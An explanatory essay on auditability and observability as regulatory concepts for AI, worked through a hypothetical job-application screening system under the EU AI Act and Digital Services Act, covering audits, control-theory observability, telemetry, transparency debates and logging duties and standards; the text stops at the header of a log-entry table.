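# Auditability and Observability as Regulatory Concepts for AI Systems

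## What are auditability and observability?

Auditability and observability are properties that an AI system and the company that runs it must have before anyone can regulate the system's behaviour. Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can obtain the evidence needed to judge a system against stated criteria. Observability is the degree to which outsiders can follow a system's behaviour and effects over time and use the data to answer their own questions. An audit ends when the auditor reaches a conclusion, while observation continues. Both terms predate AI regulation. Auditability comes from accounting, while observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines, and reached AI through software engineering.

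To enforce a rule about how an AI system behaves, regulators need evidence of how it behaved, and that is harder to get than the width of a fire door, which an inspector can simply measure. AI systems can change after they are deployed. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment, and a supplier can also replace the model overnight. The model, the code and the records usually sit on private servers. Even full access may not help much, since a model is made of billions of numbers and contains no written reasons. The European Commission gives this last difficulty as part of its case for having a law, because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision and so may struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring.

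### A system that screens job applications

Suppose a software company sells a system that reads job applications and gives each one a score from 0 to 100. A retail chain buys it and sets a cut-off of 70. Recruiters read the applications that score 70 or more and decide whom to interview. The chain rejects everyone else by email.

Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own activity. The applicants are neither, though the system affects them most. The regulator is a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026, a recruitment tool may count as high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a human recruiter has the final say (Angene, 2026, *EU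 Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

Suppose women complain that they rarely get past the screening. The provider knows how it built the system but may never see whom its customers reject. The retailer has the scores and the hiring results but cannot inspect the model. An applicant has only one email, and the regulator starts with nothing. To test the complaint, the regulator needs the applications, the sex of the applicants, their scores, the cut-off in force at the time and the version of the model that produced the scores. If the retailer kept only the applications that passed, nobody can settle the complaint afterwards, however good the law against discrimination is.

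### What an audit consists of

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that usually tests compliance with standards set in advance. This definition involves an auditor, an object, criteria, evidence and a conclusion, and each requires a decision in the screening case.

The auditor might be the provider's own staff, a hired firm or a public body. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. The audit might cover the model alone, the model together with the retailer's cut-off, or the whole hiring process, including the recruiters. This choice can change the result. For example, a model with a small gap in average scores between men and women can produce a large gap in interview rates, depending on where the cut-off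 is set.

Auditors also need a source for their criteria. One possible source is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 30% of men and 21% of women pass the screening, the ratio is 0.70 and the system fails. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that many fairness-testing tools have this rule built in and so do not suit countries outside the US, where the law is different. An auditor in Europe who uses such a tool may apply a US criterion without realizing it.

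Waltersdorfer and colleagues distinguish static artefacts, such as a document explaining a design decision, from dynamic ones, such as records collected from the running system. Investigating the complaint about the retailer requires both. The design document shows what the provider meant the score to measure, and the running records show what the system did with real applications. The auditor must then conclude whether the criteria are met, or state that the evidence is too thin to tell.

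Auditability is whatever makes an audit possible. Verma and colleagues treat it as a feature of the system and the processes around it, whereas Waltersdorfer and colleagues treat it as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete questions. An audit of a retailer fails if the retailer kept no records, even if it has nothing to hide, or if it refuses to show the records it has. A workable definition therefore has to cover both the existence of the evidence and the auditor's access to it.

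Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe two industrial projects that show why audit questions need to be asked early, because the questions determine what a system must record. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details such as the operator's name from environmental permits, and staff corrected its suggestions. The people running the system wanted to know its average confidence about each type of detail over time. This required storing version numbers, timestamps and confidence values for every run, while the staff's corrections showed where the system made mistakes. In the other project, a platform pooled health data from small app companies, and the question was whether it had checked users' consent when it collected data for a study. Answering this required a stored result from the consent check. In both projects, the partners refined their questions over several rounds.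 They could not simply record everything, because of privacy and because irrelevant records would hide the relevant ones.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), wrote about auditability long before the idea was applied to AI. In a 1996 phrase quoted by Verma and colleagues, he called an audit "an active process of making things auditable". Before an organisation can be audited, someone has to decide what to count, set up the records and win agreement that those records are the right basis for a judgement. Power's research also covered the effects of this process. According to LSE's summary, governments had moved from running things directly to governing through regulators and organisations' own controls, and numerical performance measures were introduced to make organisations "auditable" and "inspectable". The measures unintentionally changed how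 the organisations worked.

The same could happen with the retailer. If its regulator asks every quarter for the pass rates of men and women, the provider will learn to produce a good table of pass rates. Possibly no one will check whether the score is related to job performance, because no table covers it. *Auditability in the digital age* (Power, 2026) adds the more recent worry that auditing is itself becoming software, and that an audit running as an app attached to the audited company's systems draws on evidence that is not independent of that company. Power presents this as a provocation and asks researchers to study it, so it is a hypothesis about where auditing is heading.

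### Observability in control theory

An audit works from evidence that someone has decided to keep. Observability starts from a different question: how much can a watcher work out about the inside of a system from what comes out of it? The engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave this an exact form around 1960. Take a system whose internal condition at time t is a list of n numbers, the state x(t). The watcher cannot see the state, only an output y(t). In the simplest case both follow fixed linear rules:

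x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t)

The matrix A turns each state into the next, and the matrix C describes what the sensors measure. The system is observable if these measurements are enough to recover the hidden state.

There is a test for this. Applying A repeatedly gives x(t) = Aᵗ x(0), so the reading at time t is C Aᵗ x(0). The first n readings are therefore linear equations in the unknown starting state, with coefficients given by the rows of C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹. The equations have a single solution exactly when the matrix formed by stacking these rows has rank n, meaning that it contains n rows none of which is a combination of the others. If the test fails, taking more readings does not help, because Aⁿ is always a combination of lower powers of A, and so every later reading is a combination of the first n.

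A cart rolling along a track at constant speed is a simple example. Its state has two numbers, position and velocity. At each step, the position changes by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

If a sensor measures the position, then C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1). These are the rows of the stacked matrix, and neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If the sensor reads 3 and then 5, the velocity must be 2, although no sensor measured it.

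If the sensor measures velocity instead, C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1). The two rows are identical, so the rank is 1. The sensor reads 2 at every step, and these readings can't show whether the cart is at position 3 or position 3,000.

What a watcher can learn therefore depends on which outputs they see. A million velocity readings reveal no more about the cart's position than one does. Similarly, the retailer could publish its monthly interview count for ten years without anyone learning how the rejected applicants had scored. Watching over time also matters, because it takes two position readings to calculate velocity. A single day's scores may show a gap between men and women, but not whether the gap opened after the last model update. Watchers do not always need the whole state, though. Control engineers use the term functional observability for cases where a particular quantity is enough,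 as when someone only cares about the cart's speed and has a velocity sensor. A regulator with one narrow question may likewise need only a few well-chosen outputs.

Regulators and their advisers use "observability" by analogy. The rank test works only if the observer knows the matrices A and C and they stay constant. Nobody has such equations for a retailer's hiring process, where models change and recruiters get tired, so there is no rank to calculate. Regulators also usually have to get the company to install the sensors, whereas the engineer in the textbook installs them directly.

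### Observability in software engineering

Programmers borrowed the term "observability" to deal with faults that are hard to locate. A modern online service consists of many small programs that pass work to one another, and when something goes wrong, it is often unclear where. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from a widely used project for collecting data from running software, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions nobody thought of in advance, without knowing its inner workings. This requires the programs to emit data about what they are doing, and the primer describes three main kinds.

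A log is a time-stamped message about an event. In the screening system, a log might record that model version 3.1 gave application 4471 a score of 62 at 14:02:07. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of each day's applications that score 70 or more. A trace follows one request through every component that handles it. The trace of application 4471 would start at the upload, pass through the program that extracts text from the CV and the model that scores the application, and end at the email. Each step appears as a span, which records the timing and other details of one unit of work.

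If the text extractor dropped the second page of this applicant's CV, the log would show a score of 62, which looks normal, and the daily pass rate would not move. Only the trace would show that two pages went in and one came out, provided the extraction span records page counts.

AI systems change what such data contain. In *Traccia*, a paper on their own monitoring product, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) list logs of safety-filter events, metrics for data drift, and traces of the tools an AI agent called. They also distinguish observability, which is descriptive, from governance, which is prescriptive. That distinction holds whatever the product's merits, since logging a bad decision does not stop it.

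Observability as a regulatory idea also has to include access for people outside the company and information about the system's effects on people, neither of which the engineers' sense requires. In that sense, "outside" means outside the code, and the person asking the questions normally works for the company. The retailer could have excellent dashboards that applicants, researchers and the authority never see. Telemetry also tends to stop at the edge of the software, so it would record that the email went out but not what happened to the person who received it.

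### The two EU laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires certain disclosures, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, and leaves most other systems alone. General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act applies to deployers in the EU and to providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, under the scope article reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The European Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The duties for high-risk systems, including logging, start on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal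 of the European Union, 2026). National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online intermediaries, the companies that connect users with content, products and services. It applies to any that serve the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the Council of the EU, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million active users face stricter rules. The Commission supervises these very large services, and member states take the lead on the rest. The DSA would cover a job board that carries the retailer's advertisements, but not the retailer's screening system. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s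 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users at 159.1 million and list the duties that apply to the search function: risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits, data access and transparency reports.

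## How do they differ from transparency?

The DSA treats transparency reports, audits and data access as separate duties, but people often call all three "transparency". In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on EU law, Söderlund (2025) calls the word a "floating signifier", a term that different speakers use to mean different things. In its narrower sense, transparency means that those who control a system disclose information about it. If the provider of the screening system publishes a web page about how the scores work, that is transparency, even if no one can check the page or learn anything from it.

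### The case against relying on disclosure

Disclosure duties are a light and common form of regulation. A German media treaty, for example, requires platforms to publish the criteria they use to rank and recommend content. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, argue that such duties assume that publishing information makes a system visible, that seeing the system brings insight, and that insight leads regulators to sound decisions. They take this chain of assumptions from an earlier critique by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford.

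Publishing a system does not ensure that people can understand it or act on what they learn. If the provider published the entire screening model, anyone could download it, but almost nobody could work out from billions of numbers how it treats a cashier who wants to return to work after ten years at home. A specialist who did work it out might have no power to make the retailer stop using it. Rieder and Hofmann report that Ananny and Crawford also criticized advocates of transparency for overlooking differences in power and deliberate concealment, and for expecting too much of individuals acting on their own.

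Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical training to read code. Machine learning algorithms are also hard to understand because of how they work and the scale at which they operate. Publishing the screening model would end the secrecy, but a personnel manager who cannot read code would need an expert to interpret it. Even the expert might be unable to say why application 4471 scored 62, because of the third source of opacity.

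For example, users label emails as spam or not spam, and a spam filter learns how strongly each word is associated with each label. Every word in a new message then contributes to the verdict, so there is no single reason for the verdict that the company could disclose.

Often there is no single algorithm to publish either. Rieder and Hofmann describe YouTube's recommendations as the product of two deep-learning models, one that picks out hundreds of candidate videos and another that ranks them. In the hiring example, an applicant's outcome depends on the program that extracts text from the CV, the model, the retailer's cut-off and the recruiters. Leerssen writes in *Outside the Black Box* that when the social network X published the code of its ranking algorithm, the release settled some basic questions about the design but mostly confirmed that X used well-known methods. The computer scientist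 Arvind Narayanan commented that "releasing the code isn't that revealing".

Another objection to transparency is that the discloser chooses what to show. The screening provider could truthfully report that its scores predict job performance well for applicants overall, but omit how well they predict it for applicants over 50. Rieder and Hofmann draw on social research which found that organisations change under transparency rules, but not always as the rule-makers hoped. Some produce more paperwork, while others keep a tidy official account for outsiders as informal practices continue alongside it.

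Disclosure also depends on who receives it. Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. A rejected applicant who has only one email to go on and little time to investigate is unlikely to be that audience.

### Observability as a practice

Rieder and Hofmann propose observability as a more practical aim than transparency. In their account, transparency nominally describes a state that either exists or doesn't. For example, a company either has or hasn't published its ranking criteria. Observability concerns the conditions under which people can observe. It depends on what data outsiders can get, in what form and for how long, and on whether they have the skills and money to use it.

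Writing about online platforms, they distinguish a platform's conduct, meaning its policies and design decisions, from its behaviour, which also depends on its users. People's clicks train the recommendation model, the model changes what people watch, and people adapt in turn. The company does not fully control the results and may not know them. If so, even a complete account of the design would leave out much of what a regulator wants to know. Something similar could happen in hiring. Once career advisers learn what the screening system rewards, applicants will rewrite their CVs, and the scores will shift even though the model has not changed.

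The first of the proposal's three principles is to ask wider questions. Rieder and Hofmann consider bias and fairness important but narrow. They want observers to study what platforms do to cities, retail, work and public debate, and to ask whether some technologies should be in use at all. Companies hold most of the data for such studies. Rieder and Hofmann say companies refuse access and then cite the lack of independent studies as evidence that they do no harm. In hiring, a wider question might be what happens when five large employers in one town buy the same screening system. All five could reject a person with a low score, and an audit of the retailer alone would not show that.

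They judge these wider questions by the public interest. They admit that the term is vague but see that as an advantage, because it has to fit very different platforms. They expect people to keep negotiating what it means, and until people agree, there is no set standard for judging what observation finds.

The second principle is to observe over time. Rieder and Hofmann object to the "snapshot logic" behind most audit proposals, in which an inspector examines a system that will soon have changed. They describe four ways to keep watching. A company can share data with selected researchers under an agreement, or run an interface built for accountability, such as Facebook's library of advertisements. Researchers can repurpose the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, or scrape what appears on users' screens.

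In Germany, petrol stations must report their current prices in real time to a unit of the competition authority, and drivers can see them on the web and in apps. Before the country's 2017 parliamentary election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded what Google showed them when they looked up parties and candidates. Neither method would transfer easily to the screening system, because it has no public page to scrape and each applicant sees only one email. Someone would have to build a data feed, and the retailer has no obvious reason to do so voluntarily.

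The third principle is to build a shared capacity to produce knowledge. Data are of little use without expertise, computing power and funding, and observers need different kinds of evidence. A competition authority, for example, needs different evidence from a journalist studying radicalisation. Rieder and Hofmann think statistics should also be combined with methods such as ethnography, in which researchers watch how people make decisions and what those decisions mean to them. They found existing observation projects short-lived and "somewhat amateurish", and suggest permanent centres of expertise, and possibly a European Platform Observatory with public funding and legal backing. Legal backing matters because companies can otherwise withdraw access at will. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University whose plugin collected data on how advertisers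 targeted users.

The complaint that audits capture only a snapshot is fair to most AI audits so far, which Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe as manual, laborious and mostly one-off. But audits need not be one-off. The same researchers want continuous auditing, in which software collects the evidence automatically and repeats the checks at regular intervals. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, points to a slower version in the EU's rules for medical devices, under which independent bodies carry out periodic audits at least once every 12 months where required. If a provider released a new model every month, an annual audit would examine only one version in twelve, but a weekly automated check would miss none. Even a weekly check, however, tests only for what somebody wrote into it, while people who can explore the data themselves may notice something nobody thought to check.

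### Transparency and observability as rules

Leerssen compares transparency and observability as regulatory programmes that differ in content, audience and format. Transparency rules cover algorithms, parameters and reasons, while observability rules cover outcomes, decisions and information on how people use the system. The typical audience for transparency is a user, customer or competitor, whereas observability serves academics, journalists and the wider public. Transparency takes the form of periodic reports and statements, and observability uses databases and interfaces that update in real time. For example, a duty to explain in the terms of service how a recommender system works belongs to transparency, the older programme, and a searchable public archive of advertisements belongs to observability, the newer one.

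Leerssen doubts that the word "observability" does everything its inventors want. Rieder and Hofmann stress that somebody always shapes what outsiders get to see. But "observability" links seeing with knowing just as "transparency" does, and Leerssen thinks it is, if anything, a worse reminder of this shaping, because a transparent material such as glass at least stands between the viewer and the object. For him, the word's real advantage is that an observer can look around an object, at the inputs, the effects and the people involved, as well as through it to see what is inside.

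This doubt matters in practice because a live data feed, like a report, contains only what someone chose to include. By early 2024, the EU's public database of content moderation decisions held more than 4 billion entries, but none identified the post it concerned. Readers could count the platforms' decisions but not judge whether any of them was right.

Leerssen also points out that observability does not give individuals a reason they can contest. When a platform removes a post, the DSA obliges it to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement may describe the algorithm poorly, but it commits the platform to a ground that the user can challenge on appeal. Similarly, a rejected job applicant cannot learn from monthly statistics on thousands of other people why the retailer said no. But transparency and observability rules can complement each other. When a platform announces a change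 to its recommender, researchers know when to look for an effect in the data.

### Definitions of auditability

Auditability has a more settled core meaning than transparency, but definitions of auditability differ in what they require. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, which Verma and colleagues quote, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI described auditability as enabling the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes. The group placed auditability under accountability and made transparency a separate requirement. The definition does not specify who does the assessing or what the assessor is entitled to see.

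The definition by Waltersdorfer and colleagues fills part of that gap. Under it, auditability depends on whether an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for concrete questions. Their auditor is anyone with authority to examine the system for a specific purpose, and their "system" includes non-technical parts, such as the unwritten knowledge of staff. Because the definition refers to questions, a system can be auditable for one question and not for another. The retailer's records might show which model version scored each application but contain nothing about the applicants' ages. An auditor could then trace any score to its version but not determine how the system treats older people.

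Verma and colleagues apply auditability to both the system and the processes around it, and they include "reviewability", a related idea from Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in their concept. Reviewability requires an organisation to document its technical and organisational processes and to give access to logs that show the context in which it used the system, so that others can check whether it complied with the law. It concerns the whole decision rather than just the model. A reviewable hiring process, for example, would include a record of who set the cut-off at 70, when and on what grounds, which a definition limited to the model would not require.

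Verma and colleagues add that a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Whether this is right depends on the criteria and on what transparency means.

Explainability is easier to do without. An auditor can check whether two groups pass at different rates by counting the results, without knowing how the model works. The auditor can even look for causes this way, by resubmitting the same CV with a later graduation year and seeing whether the score rises. But some criteria concern the reasons for a score. If a rule requires the score to reflect only job-related qualities, counting results will not establish whether the model complies. Neither will altering a few CVs, because auditors can only test the changes they think of.

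A system can also be auditable without being transparent to the public, because the provider can open its files to an inspector while keeping them from competitors and customers. But somebody has to show the auditor the evidence, and if disclosure to one person counts as transparency, every auditable system is at least partly transparent. Verma and colleagues themselves call transparency and explainability critical contributors to effective auditing. Their claim therefore holds for public transparency, and for explainability when the audit criteria are about outcomes.

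A system can also be transparent without being auditable. A provider could publish its code, its model and a long description of both, but the system would still not be auditable if the retailer had deleted the rejected applications.

### Does the screening system disadvantage older applicants?

Suppose a trade union asks whether the retailer's screening system disadvantages applicants aged 50 and over. Disclosure, an audit and continuing observation would each give a different kind of answer.

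The provider responds by disclosing on its website that the score reflects skills, experience and qualifications, and that age is not an input. Even if this is true, a model can pick up age indirectly from the graduation dates and job histories in CVs. The union can follow up on the statement, and quote it if it proves false, but cannot learn from it how older applicants fare.

In January the market surveillance authority orders an audit and chooses the four-fifths rule to compare applicants aged 50 and over with younger ones. The auditor obtains a month of records, including the applications the retailer rejected. Of 1,000 younger applicants, 300 passed (30%), and of 250 older applicants, 70 passed (28%). The ratio is 0.93, so the auditor concludes that the system meets the criterion. If the application form had not asked for a date of birth, the auditor would have had to estimate ages from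 graduation years, which some older applicants leave out.

The conclusion is sound for January, but in March the provider installs a new version of the model, which the audit report does not cover.

Now suppose the union and a group of university researchers also receive a monthly data feed with the number of applications and passes by age group, together with the model version. In April, 300 of 1,000 younger applicants pass again, but only 50 of 250 older ones do, or 20%, so the ratio has fallen to 0.67. One bad month could be chance, but chance becomes a poor explanation if the gap persists into the summer. By September, the researchers notice that only 150 older people a month are applying. They still pass at 20%, so the ratio has not changed, but the number who pass has dropped from 50 to 30. The January criterion compared pass rates, so an auditor who reapplied it in September would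 not have had to look at who had stopped applying.

The feed doesn't show why this happened. If the retailer rewrote its job advertisement in the same week as the March update, the researchers can't tell the two causes apart. An auditor with access to both versions of the model could run the April applications through each. If the old version passes 70 of the 250 older applicants and the new one passes 50, the update is responsible. The observers found the problem, but it takes an auditor to identify the cause and reach a finding the authority can act on.

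| | Disclosure | Audit | Continuing observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Anyone who reads what the provider publishes | An independent auditor | Researchers, journalists, unions, regulators and others with access |
| What they see | The provider's own account | Records, documents and tests that bear on the criteria | Data on results and effects |
| When | Whenever the provider publishes | During the audit, and again if someone repeats it | For as long as access lasts |
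| Standard | None, beyond any legal duty to publish | Criteria fixed in advance | None fixed, so observers bring their own |
| Who chooses the question | The provider, or the lawmaker who wrote the duty | Whoever sets the criteria | The observers, within the limits of the data |
| Finding on older applicants | Age is not an input | The system met the criterion in January | The gap opened after March, and fewer older people now apply |
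| What it misses | How older applicants fare | Later versions, and people who never apply | The cause |

Observers are rarely free to ask any question they like. Academic researchers can use the DSA to obtain non-public data only for work that contributes to understanding "systemic risks". Leerssen acknowledges that the category is very broad, but objects to tying research to aims that a regulator has defined. Descriptive or theoretical work with no obvious link to enforcement may later turn out to be what an investigation needed.

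### The case for disclosure

Disclosure has a stronger case than this comparison suggests. Its critics show that publishing information is not enough to hold anyone to account, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. Most applicants could not understand the screening model, but journalists, scientists and specialist lawyers might, and they can report problems on other people's behalf. If they do and nothing happens, the fault lies with whoever should have acted on the information.

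The critique of disclosure can also be convenient for companies, because it gives a provider a reason to keep its model secret and offer an explanation instead. Explainability tools often work by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates the first, but the imitation cannot match the original in every case. Different tools can also name different factors for the same decision. One might attribute an applicant's score to a gap in employment, and another to the shortness of their last job. The provider picks the tool, and nobody without access to the model can check the result. Critics of disclosure complain that the discloser chooses what to show, but this complaint applies at least as strongly to explanations, and also to data feeds when the company decides which fields to include.

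Some systems are also simple enough for disclosure to work as its advocates hope. Suppose the screening system were a table of points that started every applicant at 100 and took off two points for each year since their last qualification. Someone who qualified 30 years ago would lose 60 points and fall below the cut-off of 70. Anyone who read the table would see the problem without an audit or a data feed. Burrell's last kind of opacity would not arise, and only secrecy would keep people from understanding the system.

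Rieder and Hofmann could accept much of this. They present observability as a practical response to the failures of transparency, and they allow for company reports, legal inquiries and whistleblowers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. With a large model that changes often and depends on its users, outsiders will usually learn more from data on outcomes than from the code, but a fixed formula is better evidence than data on its outcomes.

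Other legal scholars regard audit access as a kind of transparency. The law professor Frank Pasquale calls it "qualified transparency", meaning that a trusted body sees everything it needs, including trade secrets, but must keep it confidential. Söderlund finds this arrangement in the AI Act. Market surveillance authorities may examine a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. If they still cannot tell whether the system complies, they may ask for the source code.

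The label is accurate because auditors depend on disclosure, but handing over documents does not amount to an audit. Söderlund likewise argues that for qualified transparency to work, the body must also have technical and social expertise, freedom from outside pressure, and the power to impose sanctions.

Under qualified transparency, the public also has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining whether Google favoured its own services in search results. In Pasquale's account, which Söderlund retells, the FTC closed the investigation soon after a recommendation to sue, and the public received only a short statement. The European Commission pursued similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Americans could not check whether the FTC had been right to stop, because the agency had received the evidence in confidence.

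Söderlund nevertheless concludes that enforcement of EU technology law depends more on what oversight bodies can see than on what individuals can. This puts a heavy burden on the authorities. Once the relevant technical standards are in place, the provider of a hiring system will be able to carry out the AI Act's pre-market assessment itself. The market surveillance authority may then be the first outsider to see the documents, and only if it asks for them.

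## What must a deployed AI system record?

An authority that asks how a system behaved can learn little beyond what the system recorded at the time. The AI Act spreads the rules for making, keeping, handing over and using these records across five articles, but none of them lists what a hiring system must record.

### From recording to access

Article 12, reproduced with its amended dates on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help show when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

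The screening provider must therefore build logging into the product. The retailer's duty to leave it switched on has to come from Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 26*), because Article 12 does not impose that duty.

Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list of fields to log. A system of this kind, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a database, must log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator could not use a minimal log to find the people whom the system failed to recognise.

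Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs that the AI system generated automatically and that the company controls. If recruiters enter their decisions in the retailer's ordinary personnel software, the six-month rule may not apply to those entries.

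Six months is a short time to keep logs when a problem develops slowly. In the example of the older applicants, the gap opened with an update in March, and researchers were still studying it in September. If the retailer deletes its logs after six months, an auditor who arrives on 1 October will find nothing from before 1 April, so the January and February records that would show how the previous version treated real applicants will be missing. Meeting the six-month minimum may not be an adequate defence, because the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, but nobody has yet settled what period suits a hiring system.

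ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* says that a provider must give an authority access to the logs under its control on reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate, so an authority investigating the retailer would need to write to both companies. Since the 2026 amendments, published by the Official Journal of the European Union, a national equality body can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Where the EU's AI Office supervises a system directly, it can order the company to retain data, which matters when a log is about to expire.

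The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the system, but none of these articles lets applicants, unions or researchers see the logs. The five articles make a system more auditable for public authorities but do very little for observability.

### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. That chapter includes Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 but not Article 72, on monitoring after sale.

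Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has almost no practical effect because the postponed chapter contains both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that first sells its screening system in November 2027 could keep selling the same type and model to new customers without the logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a retailer's system has no such deadline. If regulators treat a new version of the model as a significant design change, few hiring systems will stay exempt for long.

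### What the logging standards add

Two technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard connects the technical groundwork in the international one to the AI Act. Once the Official Journal cites a European standard of this kind, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

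Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. Smith wrote that day that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. An undated catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. Another entry, made while the European edition was at the enquiry stage, gave 14 June 2027 as that edition's publication date. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the duties begin.

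ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft put to a vote in late 2025, requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives a procedure for this in a non-binding guide. The provider starts from its inventory of risks and, for each measure against a risk, asks whether it will need evidence of some event. If so, the provider designs a record to supply that evidence.

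In the screening system, one risk is that the model marks down older applicants, and one measure against it is a monthly comparison of pass rates. That comparison needs a score, a cut-off and an age band for every application, so the system should log all three. But a provider that never thought of age as a risk would have no reason to log age bands, and would discover the omission only when someone complained. AESIA's own example, a system for promoting employees, shows how easily a necessary field can be left out. The guide suggests an alert for when the system often promotes people of a certain gender or ethnicity, but the profile fields it gives as examples are education, work experience and skills, which aren't enough to compute the alert.

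The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It partly addresses this by requiring technical documentation that explains and justifies how the provider chose which events to log. An auditor can then question that choice, for instance by asking why a hiring system does not record age.

Under the draft, three kinds of event can trigger an entry. The first arises in ordinary operation, such as a software error, an unusual input, or a user's request and its outcome. The second occurs when automated monitoring detects an attack, unwanted bias or drift (a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance). The third is human intervention. An entry can hold a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, an event-type code, the data themselves and a severity level.

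The draft's requirements for log entries focus mainly on faults. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the required information includes error codes, severity and the steps the system took to recover, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. This helps an engineer looking for a crash, but discrimination seldom produces an error code. For example, a model can score every applicant over the age of 50 five points too low without triggering an error.

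EN 18229-1 does more for the deployer. According to VDE, it covers events for deployer monitoring and the content of the instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. If the retailer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Good instructions might have the retailer check every week how many CVs lost a page during text extraction. But the provider writes the instructions, so it largely decides which faults in its own product the deployer will look for.

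### Who decides what traceability requires?

Article 12 calls for "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act does not define traceability. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The Act leaves that detail to European standards, but the Commission's request for those standards does not settle it either. The request calls for logging specifications that enable traceability, which repeats the Act's aim without specifying the data.

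The ISO/IEC draft defines "log", "audit" and "auditability" but not "traceability". It gives some practical rules, for example that entries should carry timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order of the events. It also requires systems to let related entries be connected, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The provider, which is the company the rule is meant to constrain, makes all three judgements in the first instance.

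No single list of fields would suit every use of AI. AESIA's guide applies the same articles to promotions, insulin delivery and face recognition at work, but an insulin pump needs to log glucose levels before and after each dose, which would be absurd in a hiring system. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft. Neither point rules out a short list for hiring, which the Act already singles out as high-risk, like the one it has for remote biometric identification.

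### A log entry for one rejected application

The following entry records the scoring of job application 4471. Its fields follow suggestions by ISO/IEC and AESIA, adapted to hiring. The Act does not expressly require any of them for this use.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
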